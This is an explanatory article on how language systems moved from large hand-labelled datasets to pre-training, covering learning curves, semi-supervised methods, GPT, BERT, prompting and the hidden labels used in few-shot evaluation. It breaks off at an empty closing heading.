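# From large labelled datasets to pre-training and data quality in language models

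## What did language systems learn from before pre-training?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. People now use such programs to write, translate, answer questions and sort documents. Developers usually train one on a huge body of ordinary text (pre-training), then adjust it with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Researchers were asking how much data training needs, and whether better data can make up for having less of it, before these models existed.

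Until about 2018, most language systems had little or no pre-training. A team that wanted a program to recognise spam, or to find the names in a news story, collected examples of that task, got people to write the correct answer beside each, and trained a program to reproduce the answers. Each new task needed a new labelled collection.

### Learning from answers

Supervised learning trains a program to reproduce the answers in a set of labelled examples. If the program has to decide whether a film review is positive, each labelled example is a review paired with the answer somebody has assigned to it, "positive" or "negative". A simple program of this kind gives every word in the vocabulary an adjustable number, called a parameter, which starts at zero. The program adds up the numbers of the words in a review and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Whenever that answer disagrees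 with the label, the training procedure raises or lowers the numbers of the words in that review. After several thousand reviews, "superb" has a high number, "tedious" has a low one, and "the" is near zero.

Accuracy on the training reviews is a poor guide to how well this has worked. If the only training review that mentions Rotterdam is hostile, the procedure will give "Rotterdam" a negative number, which helps on that review but wrongly lowers the score of every later review that mentions the city. With few reviews and many thousands of distinct words, the procedure can use coincidences like this to get every training example right while learning little about which words express praise or blame. Researchers detect this problem, called overfitting, by measuring accuracy on test data, which are labelled reviews kept out of training.

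*Learning from Web*, Schetinin's review of text-classification methods, describes a program that sorted documents by topic. As the program used more words to recognise each topic, its error on the training documents could keep falling, but its performance on new documents dropped quickly beyond about 20 words. One remedy is to limit the number of words the program uses, and the other is to provide more labelled examples. With a few hundred reviews that mention Rotterdam, the accidental pattern disappears.

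### Where the labels came from

Linguists supplied the labels for one of the most used collections, the Penn Treebank. A team at the University of Pennsylvania built it between 1989 and 1992 from over 4.5 million words of American English, with the part of speech marked on every word. More than half of the text also has a tree for each sentence, showing how its words group into phrases. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes how the team reduced the labour by having a program guess each word's part of speech and people correct the guesses. In an early trial, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics took 20 minutes per 1,000 words to correct the guesses and 44 minutes to mark the text from scratch. The corrected text also had fewer errors (4.0% against 5.4%).

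After a month's practice, an annotator could correct part-of-speech tags for more than 3,000 words an hour. Correcting syntactic trees was much slower, at roughly 750 words an hour, and annotators were still getting faster after two months. Marcus and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, five part-timers working three hours a day would produce about 2.5 million words a year, with each sentence corrected once.

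Some words are hard to label at any speed. In Katharine Hepburn's line "Grant can be outspoken—but not by anyone I know", the last words turn "outspoken" from an adjective into a form of the verb "outspeak". Other cases have no settled answer, so annotators could give a word two labels when they could not decide. Even when correcting the same machine output, two annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words on average. Labels are therefore judgements, and a test built from them reflects the annotators' mistakes and quirks.

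Film reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) didn't need to be labelled by hand, because reviewers had already given star ratings. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, turned such reviews into a public dataset. Stanford's page for it lists 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, plus unlabelled ones. According to Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews*, four stars or fewer out of ten counts as negative, seven or more counts as positive, and no film contributes more than 30 reviews. The labelled reviews exclude those with five or six stars, which a person would also find hard to sort, so a high score on this test is no evidence that a system can classify lukewarm writing.

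Few tasks come with ready-made labels like the star ratings on reviews. By the mid-2010s researchers were training neural networks with millions of parameters, which needed more labelled examples than a team of linguists could supply, so they turned to crowd workers, people paid for small jobs over the internet. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015), Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new sentences: one that must be true of the scene, one that might be, and one that cannot be. Pairing each new sentence with its caption gave about 570,000 sentence pairs. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD, 2016), Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues had workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and write more than 100,000 questions whose answers were stretches of text from those paragraphs.

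### The learning curve

How many labels are enough? Researchers answer by training the same program on larger and larger sets and plotting its test error. Over a wide middle range the result often fits a simple formula:

error = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of labelled examples, a sets the overall level of error, and b sets how fast error falls. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported curves of this shape in 2017 for translation, speech recognition and other tasks. The formula is a fit to measurements and may not hold for a new task.

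Halving the error requires multiplying n by 2^(1/b), which is about ten when b = 0.3. A review classifier with 20% error after 1,000 examples would then reach 10% after 10,000, 5% after 100,000 and 2.5% after a million. The first halving takes 9,000 new labels and the third takes 900,000. If the labels contain mistakes, the measured error levels off above zero however many examples there are.

### More data or better methods?

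Under a formula like this, each additional label helps less than the last, but more labels keep helping. A field that tests all its methods on one small collection may therefore be studying them at the wrong scale. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research made that case with an experiment.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four kinds of program to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so hiding it produces a labelled example without human labelling. Pre-training applies the same method to all words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of English, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem, and trained the programs on growing portions of it. They tested on a million words of the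 *Wall Street Journal*, which was not in the training text. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, all four programs were still improving at a billion words, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text.

The companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, showed that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. The methods' rankings also changed with more data. A crude program that only counted which words had appeared just before and just after each confusable word was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. If that holds elsewhere, many published comparisons on small collections established less than their authors thought.

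The gains were slow, though. On "then" and "than", one program's error rate fell from 3.8% after a million words to 1.2% after a billion. Fitting the formula above to those two points gives b of about 0.16, so halving the error takes about 70 times as much data. For "among" and "between", the error fell only from 18.2% to 9.8%, which gives b of about 0.09 and a factor of more than 2,000. Such slow gains are acceptable when examples are free, but hopeless when somebody has to be paid for each one. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word corpus would take 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour. They also examined a sample of the errors that remained after a billion words. In 57% of them, an informative word had never appeared in training, which more text might fix. In 42%, the nearby words that the program used were not enough to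 determine the right choice, so more text of the same kind would not help.

Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, generalized the finding. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), they held that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". They pointed out that speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest even though both are harder than sorting documents. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, so examples of the whole task are plentiful, whereas people draw sentence trees only when researchers pay for them. They advised researchers to learn from unlabelled text instead of hoping for annotated data. Google had already released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of web pages, and Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* summed up the company's experience as "there's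 no data like more data". The pages were unfiltered and full of spelling mistakes, but Halevy and colleagues thought the amount of data outweighed these flaws.

Their article is an essay with examples and reports no controlled comparison of its own. Banko and Brill's experiment is firmer evidence, but only for one narrow kind of task, where labels were free and nearly always right. Neither compares spending a fixed budget on more examples with spending it on better ones.

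### Getting by with fewer labels

Some researchers had been working on exactly that budget. David Lewis and William Gale of AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to pick out news headlines on a given subject, such as bonds or Burma. If one headline in a thousand belongs to the subject, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none at all, and a person will have labelled 500 headlines to no purpose. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, let the half-trained program choose instead. They started from three headlines known to belong to the subject and trained a classifier that gives every other headline a probability of belonging. They then labelled the four whose probabilities lay around 0.5, where the program was closest to guessing, retrained, and repeated this 249 times, which made 999 labels. (The labels came from the news agency's own keywords, so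 no person had to supply them during the trial.)

In most cases, fewer than 1,000 headlines chosen this way did as well as 100,000 or more chosen at random, and in some cases the number of labelled headlines needed fell 500-fold. For six of the ten subjects, the 999 chosen headlines produced a better classifier than all 319,463 headlines together. Extra correct data should not make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale concluded that their training method used large sets badly, which made the small sets look better by comparison. A factor of several hundred therefore partly reflects rare subjects and a weak classifier. Part of the reduction is real, though, since Banko and Brill also got more accuracy per label by choosing uncertain cases. They had to mix in an equal number of random cases, because choosing only hard ones skewed the sample.

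Another approach was to learn from unlabelled documents as well. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, trained a classifier on a few labelled documents and used it to estimate the probability that each unlabelled document belonged to each class. They then retrained it on all the documents, weighting the guessed labels by those probabilities, and repeated the process until the results settled. The unlabelled documents help because they show which words occur together. For example, if "homework" marks a page about a university course in the labelled documents, and "lecture" often appears in unlabelled pages containing "homework", then "lecture" becomes evidence too, even if no labelled page contained it.

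The method was tested on identifying which of 20 internet discussion groups a message came from. It reached 70% accuracy with 600 labelled messages and 10,000 unlabelled ones. Without the unlabelled messages, it needed 2,000 labelled ones to reach the same accuracy. With only 40 labelled messages, adding the unlabelled ones raised accuracy from 27% to 43%.

The method assumes that documents form clusters that match the classes. Nigam and colleagues warned that when they do not, unlabelled text can make the classifier worse. Banko and Brill found a similar problem when they had ten classifiers label new text and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% after 500 million. Shams (2014), in *Semi-supervised Classification for Natural Language Processing*, describes spam filters that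 also learned from unlabelled mail and won a contest in 2006. When two other researchers repeated the exercise on different mail, most of those filters did worse than versions trained only on labelled mail. One filter's error score was 0.230 with the unlabelled mail and 0.030 without it.

### Two meanings of "data-efficient"

Nigam's method needed fewer than a third as many labels as ordinary training, but it needed 10,600 messages in total, compared with 2,000. The term "data-efficient" is ambiguous here because it can refer to the number of labels or the total number of messages.

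Label efficiency is how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given performance on a task. Text efficiency is how few tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-training text it needs to do so. One can improve while the other worsens. A model today that can learn a new task from a dozen examples is very label-efficient, but it may have been pre-trained on trillions of tokens. Claims that a model "learns from little data" almost always refer to label efficiency.

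Which kind of efficiency matters depends on what is scarce. A hospital with forty labelled case notes needs label efficiency, and it can start from a model that someone else has trained on web text. A language with only a few million written words may have no such model, so how good a model for it can get depends on text efficiency.

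## How can unlabelled text take the place of labelled examples?

Banko and Brill trained models to choose between "then" and "than", using the writer's choice as the label. Pre-training extends this method to every word of a text, so a sentence yields almost as many labelled examples as it has words.

### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the words "So long and thanks for". A language model reads them and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which in their example is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the next word in the text is "all", then "all" is the correct answer.

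The penalty for the prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82. If the next token had been "that", with a probability of 0.08, the penalty would have been 2.53. The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the model is heavily penalized for ruling out a word that the writer then uses.

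The six words "So long and thanks for all" contain five such predictions. (The probabilities in the first four rows are invented.)

| Words the model reads | Next word in the text | Probability | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| So | long | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| So long | and | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| So long and | thanks | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| So long and thanks | for | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | 0.82 |

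The loss is the average of these penalties:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

N is the number of predictions. Here the penalties add up to 7.95, so the loss is 1.59. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4.9, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about five equally likely words.

Training lowers the loss in small steps, as it did for the review classifier. For each batch of text, the training program works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

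A model needs more than grammar to lower this loss. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends with "flowers". A model can predict that last word better if it has learned that all three are flowers. To complete "The square root of 4 is", it needs some arithmetic, and to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it needs a fact about literature. In the same way, it picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training text. If "The professor said that" usually continues with "he" in that text, the model may come to associate professors with men.

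### Pre-trained networks as a starting point

One way to use what a network has learned from unlabelled text is to continue training it on labelled examples. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, did this at Google with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it as a list of numbers. They trained a network on unlabelled text, then used the resulting parameters, instead of the usual random values, as the starting point for training on labelled documents. In the first stage, they trained the network either to predict the next word or to read a whole document and then reproduce it from memory (an autoencoder).

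The IMDb experiment used 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training. The average review has 241 words, so a labelled review provides one label but about 240 next words to predict. Without pre-training, the network misclassified 13.50% of the test reviews. Pre-training it as an autoencoder reduced the error to 7.24%. Pre-training it on next-word prediction reduced the error to 7.64% according to the paper's results table, though the paper's text gives 8.98%.

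Dai and Le's second test, on single sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, shows how much the benefit of pre-training depended on the amount of text. There were only about 8,500 training sentences, averaging 22 words, and pre-training on those alone did not reduce the error, which was 20.3% with or without the autoencoder. Adding the IMDb text cut the error to 18.6%, and with 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon it fell to 16.7%. Another team had labelled 215,154 extra phrases for the same problem, and only one of the seven methods trained on those labels beat 16.7%. The unlabelled reviews therefore helped about as much as a very large labelling effort. But they were still film reviews, and Howard (2018) objected in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that the method needed millions of documents from the task's own domain to perform well, which few tasks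 have.

OpenAI's first GPT model (2018) did not need pre-training text from the task's own domain. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained a single network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance novels, then fine-tuned copies of it on exam questions, news, image captions and other material. The network was a transformer, which can draw directly on every earlier token in its input (up to 512 tokens for GPT) instead of compressing the text into a running memory. The books helped partly because they contain long stretches of continuous text, in which distant words can help predict the next one.

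Fine-tuning GPT required few changes to the model. To classify a review, the researchers added one small layer that converted the last layer's output at the final token into a probability for each label. The penalty was again −log p, with p now the probability of the correct label, and training adjusted all the parameters. For tasks with several parts, the researchers joined the parts into a single string of text. When comparing two sentences, they put a marker between them. For a multiple-choice question, they attached each candidate answer to the passage and the question, and scored each string separately. Three passes over the labelled examples were usually enough.

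GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, but its network was also new, so this doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. Radford and colleagues also trained the same transformer on the same labels from random starting values. Its average score over eight tasks was 59.9, against 74.7 with pre-training. The average mixes accuracies with other measures, so the gap has no exact meaning. The gains were uneven. On a test of how similar two sentences are, with about 5,700 labelled examples, pre-training raised the score from 30.9 to 82.0. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 2,490 labelled examples, it raised the score only from 53.8 to 56.0, and an older system trained on several tasks at once scored 61.7.

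A few months later, Google changed the training task. A model that reads from left to right can't use the words after the one it is predicting, though they often determine the answer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained a transformer to predict 15% of the tokens in each passage from the words on both sides. In "So long and ___ for all the fish", for instance, the words "for all" help to identify "thanks". The researchers hid most of the chosen tokens, but left a tenth in place and replaced another tenth with random tokens, so that the model would also learn to handle text without gaps, like the labelled examples used later. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another, which could again be checked against the original text.

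BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, 800 million from the books used to train GPT and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia. On the same eight language tasks, the large version, with 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1 against GPT's 75.1. A smaller version, which Devlin and colleagues built to match GPT in size, scored 79.6. This suggests that hiding words is the better training method, but BERT had also read four times as much text, and the scores don't show how much each difference contributed. On the task with 2,490 sentence pairs, where GPT had done poorly, the large BERT scored 70.1. Pre-training took more computation than fine-tuning but had to happen only once, and fine-tuning for any of the tasks then took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

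### Turning a task into a prediction

All of these systems still needed a labelled set for each task, though a smaller one. A left-to-right language model can remove that need for many tasks, because they can be written as predicting the next word.

A language model can sort film reviews into positive and negative without seeing any labelled reviews. We can add the words "Overall, the film was" to the end of a review and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "good" and "bad" as the next word. If the review is "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat", "bad" might get 0.03 and "good" 0.01. The classifier ignores all other words and answers "negative". This works because, in ordinary text, people who complain about a plot tend not to finish by calling the film good.

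Comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" directly can mislabel a review, because writers use some words more than others whatever the subject. Suppose that after "Overall, the film was", with no review in front of it, the model gives "good" a probability of 0.05 and "bad" 0.01. After a mixed review that ends with the reviewer walking out, it gives "good" 0.04 and "bad" 0.03, so the direct comparison labels the review positive. Dividing each probability by its value without the review shows how much the review changed it. The results are 0.8 for "good" and 3 for "bad", so the corrected label is negative. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used this kind of division on three multiple-choice tests, after finding on labelled data that it helped. Choosing the wording and checking the result still require some labelled examples, even when training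 uses none.

In 2018, the GPT researchers had already tested a language model on tasks for which it had no labelled examples. To classify a review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. For other tasks they used similar methods, such as choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability after the passage. The scores rose steadily as pre-training went on.

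In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that a model can learn specific tasks from ordinary text. Any labelled example can be written out as text, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training minimises −log p of the French tokens given everything before them. The language-modelling loss on that text includes the same terms, plus terms for all the other tokens. If a model reached the lowest possible loss on the text, it would also reach the lowest possible loss on the translation examples inside it. Such examples occur naturally on web pages. In their training text, the researchers found someone saying that he hated the word "perfume" and that it was somewhat better in French, "parfum".

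The argument applies only to a model that reaches the lowest possible loss, which no real model does, and only to tasks that the text contains. In a small-scale version of this set-up, the researchers found that models still learned the tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

They then tested the idea with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages (40 gigabytes of text). It did very well at next-word prediction, reaching a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Treebank, down from a previous best of 46.5, without any training on that collection. Its results on other tasks were closer to a proof of concept. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. The summaries scored barely above three sentences picked at random from the article. The score fell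 by 6.4 points without the hint, though, so the hint did prompt some summarising.

GPT-2's best result of this kind was on CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents. It scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, matching or beating three of the four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. A system based on BERT was near the human score of 89. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the scores on such tasks were far from the best of the time, but that it expected them to rise with more computing power and more text.

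Brown and colleagues tested that expectation a year later with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. They also changed how a user specifies a task. In the zero-shot setting, the input contains only an instruction in plain language. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting includes as many as fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by the case to be solved. The model answers by continuing the text. Its parameters don't change, so nothing it gets from the examples carries over to the next input.

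On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone (zero-shot). One worked example raised that to 68.0%, and the few-shot input to 71.2%. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that had been through fine-tuning for the task, scored 50.1%. GPT-3 was 16 times larger, so the comparison says little about prompting versus fine-tuning for a model of a given size. It does show that a big enough body of unlabelled text could outweigh a task's own labelled set. (The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in. They judged that the overlap made little difference on most tests.)

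On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with a few dozen. The examples were about other subjects, so they can have supplied few of the missing facts. More likely, they showed what an answer should look like. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of the training text. Results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, support this reading. Nothing in the passage shows that it must end there, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. With several fill-in-the-blank examples in the input, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but with only one it fell to 72.5%. Jurafsky and Martin also report that examples with wrong answers can still improve results. An example in a prompt therefore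 mostly identifies the task and the format of the answer, unlike a labelled example in supervised learning.

### Why pre-training reduces the need for labels

The usual explanation is that pre-training builds features that later tasks can reuse. A feature is a quantity that the network computes on the way to its prediction. For example, keeping track of whether a reviewer liked the film helps the network predict how the review will end. If the network already computes something like this, a few labels are enough to connect it to the answer "positive". By contrast, the simple classifier that adds up one number per word must learn all of those numbers from labelled reviews.

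Pre-training evidently teaches a network how to combine words, as well as what single words mean. The GPT researchers copied different numbers of pre-trained layers before fine-tuning. If only word meanings mattered, copying the first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, would have been enough. Instead, each additional layer improved the results, and copying all of them gave up to 9% more on a large set of sentence pairs. Dai and Le's results support this. When they started their Rotten Tomatoes network from word meanings learned on Google News, its error was 20.5%, no better than without them. These experiments show that the benefit comes from the upper layers, but not which features those layers learn.

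Pre-training may also help simply by giving a network an easier starting point, since networks can be hard to train from random values. One of Dai and Le's experiments separates this effect from the other. They used 560,000 labelled summaries of Wikipedia articles to train a network that read letter by letter and sorted the summaries into 14 classes. It got 13.64% wrong when it started from random values, and 1.50% wrong after pre-training to predict the next letter. But a network with no pre-training got only 1.32% wrong when they trained it to predict the label after every letter, with increasing weight, instead of only at the end. With that many labels, a better training procedure worked as well as pre-training. On the 20 discussion groups from the last section, with only 11,293 training messages, the same procedure raised the error from 18.0% to 71.6%, while pre-training cut it to 15.3%.

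Neither explanation deals fully with an older worry. Someone who adjusts hundreds of millions of parameters on a few thousand examples should get severe overfitting, as with the review classifier that learned to dislike Rotterdam, and yet fine-tuned models do well on new data. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning really needs. They froze the pre-trained parameters and wrote the fine-tuned ones as

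θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the full list of pre-trained parameters, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that converts z into a change to all the parameters. Each number in z sets how far the network moves in one random direction. Training adjusts only z, which starts at zero, so it begins from the pre-trained model. The researchers tried different values of d to find the smallest that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. They call this value the intrinsic dimension of the task.

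For RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with about 355 million parameters, 207 sliders were enough to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with roughly 3,700 labelled examples. A similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions took 774. BERT-Base, which is smaller and older, needed 1,608 and 8,030 sliders for the same two tasks. The sliders' directions were chosen at random, without regard to paraphrases, so 207 of them could hardly lead to a good setting unless good settings were very common near the pre-trained model.

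The researchers then pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 training steps. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, although pre-training used no data from any of the tasks. Across more than a dozen existing models, it also tended to be lower for larger models, but the models differ in training method as well as size.

A small d matters because of a theoretical bound on overfitting. For a model tuned with d sliders on m labelled examples, the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at most an amount proportional to √(d/m). With d = 207 and m = 3,700, the square root is about 0.24. With all 355 million parameters in place of d, it is about 310, which is too large to be informative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so 0.24 isn't a prediction of the gap. But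 the calculation shows how a huge model could learn from a few thousand examples without severe overfitting, because the bound depends on the number of sliders rather than the number of parameters.

The 90% threshold is lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the sliders have to reach only 76.5%, which means over 50% more mistakes. The bound covers only models tuned with sliders, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, stays within such a small space. They also leave open why learning to predict next words or hidden words lowers the dimension of tasks the model has never met. Reusable features would explain it, since a network that already computes what a task requires needs only a small change to use it in the output. This link between the two findings is plausible, but neither experiment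 tests it.

### Skills the text does not cover

If a model learns tasks from examples scattered through its text, it should do badly at tasks missing from that text. GPT-2's training data accidentally provided something close to a test of this. The researchers had removed web pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text. Given a few example pairs and an English sentence to translate into French, the model scored 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That is slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically compiled dictionary. It did better from French into English, scoring 11.5, because it could write good English, but the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5.

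A lack of relevant training text doesn't explain every failure. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on ANLI, in which the system judges whether one sentence follows from another, although these tasks require little beyond ordinary English. The loss also rewards predicting what a writer is likely to have written next, whether or not it is true. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 answered "California" with a probability of 59.2%, though the correct answer is Alaska. Training on labelled examples for that task would have penalised the answer directly.

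*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far of what happens when a kind of text is missing from a model's training data. The researchers trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and an identical one on modern web pages. The old text contains no computer programs, though the filtering was imperfect and the model knew a few things about the Second World War. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers then put several short Python programs in the input, asked for a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The model trained on old text did far worse than the modern one. Larger versions improved slowly, and every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change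 to one of the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model produced the decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus.

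## How many labelled examples does a pre-trained model still need?

Pre-training reduces the number of labelled examples a task needs, but a model may still need anywhere from none to several thousand. The number depends on the task, the model, and whether researchers count the labels they used to choose their settings.

### Fine-tuning against training from scratch

ULMFiT, which Howard developed with Sebastian Ruder, has three stages. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. They then continued this training on text from the task itself, still without labels, to adapt the network from encyclopedia articles to film reviews. Finally, they added two small layers that output a probability for each label, and trained the network on the labelled examples.

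When Howard and Ruder adjusted all the layers at once in that last stage, the error reached its lowest point early and then rose, as the network overfitted and lost what it had learned in pre-training. They did better by adjusting the top layer first, including one more layer after each pass through the data, and changing the lower layers in smaller steps.

On the IMDb reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labels matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on 10,000. For sorting news stories by topic, ULMFiT with 100 labels matched a network trained from scratch on 2,000, or on 5,000 when it could also use 100,000 unlabelled stories. So much of the reduction in labels came from unlabelled text of the same kind as the task, as it had for Dai and Le.

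The advantage of pre-training shrinks as labels become plentiful. With all the labelled IMDb reviews in use, skipping pre-training on Wikipedia raised the error only from 5.00% to 5.63%. On a smaller set of about 5,500 questions sorted by type, skipping it nearly doubled the error, from 5.69% to 10.67%.

### What a prompt is worth

In ordinary fine-tuning, the new output layer starts from random numbers, and the model has to learn what each label means from the examples. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) measures how many labelled examples can be saved by putting the task into words. One of its tasks, BoolQ, pairs a passage with a yes-or-no question. The prompted version adds a few words to introduce the question and a gap after it, and fine-tuning trains the model to fill the gap with the correct word, "Yes" or "No". The ordinary and prompted versions both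 started from the pre-trained model RoBERTa-Large and trained on the same labelled examples, from 10 up to the full dataset.

Le Scao and Rush then calculated how many fewer examples the prompted version needed to reach the same accuracy, averaged over all the accuracy levels that both versions reached. The prompt saved about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs, 750 on BoolQ, 280 on the smaller entailment test RTE and 90 on a task with only 250 examples. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the prompt hurt, and the model needed about 420 more examples with it. Some of these estimates are imprecise, such as the saving of 384 ± 378 examples on a reading comprehension test.

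To help explain the gain, the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names, which carry no information about the answer before training. On MNLI the gain was still worth about 3,350 labelled examples, down from 3,500, but on the 250-example task it fell from 90 to 12. This suggests that the model relies on already knowing what "yes" means when labels are few, but can learn any answer word when there are many, and still gains from having the task written as a sentence with a gap.

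### Labels that nobody counts

Le Scao and Rush reported results for the best prompt wording on each task, but someone has to find that wording first. Howard and Ruder chose their training settings using 2,500 held-out labelled IMDb reviews, a tenth of the training set. A team with only 100 labels could not have done that.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that this problem ran through the whole field. Researchers would report learning from 32 examples after using hundreds or thousands more to choose the prompt, the settings and when to stop training. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, and reserve "true few-shot learning" for work in which the few examples are the only labels used for any decision. A team with extra labels could train on them, so a method that uses 32 training examples and 300 validation examples should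 be compared with ordinary training on all 332. CLIP, an OpenAI image model known for classifying photographs without training on the categories, is an extreme case. Its developers tuned its prompts and label names on a training set of 1.28 million labelled images.

To find out how much the hidden labels contribute, Perez and colleagues asked GPT-2, GPT-3 and related models for facts such as Dante's birthplace, with five worked examples in the input and about 12 candidate wordings for each type of fact. To choose a wording using only the five examples, they hid each example in turn and measured the probability the model gave to its answer, given the other four. Wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best one, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method picked the best wording 21% of the time,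 against 9% for a random pick. Raising the number of examples to 40, which they tried on the smaller models, did not clearly help.

The best wording was chosen because it had the highest accuracy on the held-out questions, so some of its lead may be luck. But the researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tests, averaged 77.2 with the best settings. It averaged 73.0 when its settings were chosen by the same method of hiding one part of the 32 training examples at a time. The lower score is below those of two older methods that ADAPET had appeared to beat.

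Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze, who had developed those older methods, replied within months. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021), they argued that nobody needs to find the best prompt wording. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model for each of several wordings, uses the models together to label unlabelled examples, and trains a final classifier on those examples. They wrote 23 wordings for each of three tasks and trained on 10 or 100 labelled examples plus 1,000 unlabelled ones. The final classifier beat the best single wording. Four wordings were nearly as good as 23, and accuracy barely changed when more than half of the wordings were random noise.

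They then tried PET on RAFT, a collection of 11 practical classification tasks with no public labels for tuning or testing. PET came close to non-expert humans on seven of them. Because Schick and Schütze had worked out their method on other datasets, they did not need labels from the RAFT tasks to settle it. This answers the objection for classification tasks where some unlabelled text is available, but not for results that depend on one hand-picked prompt. For those, the remedy is to add the validation examples to the reported total, as Perez and colleagues recommend.

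### Fifty examples or five thousand

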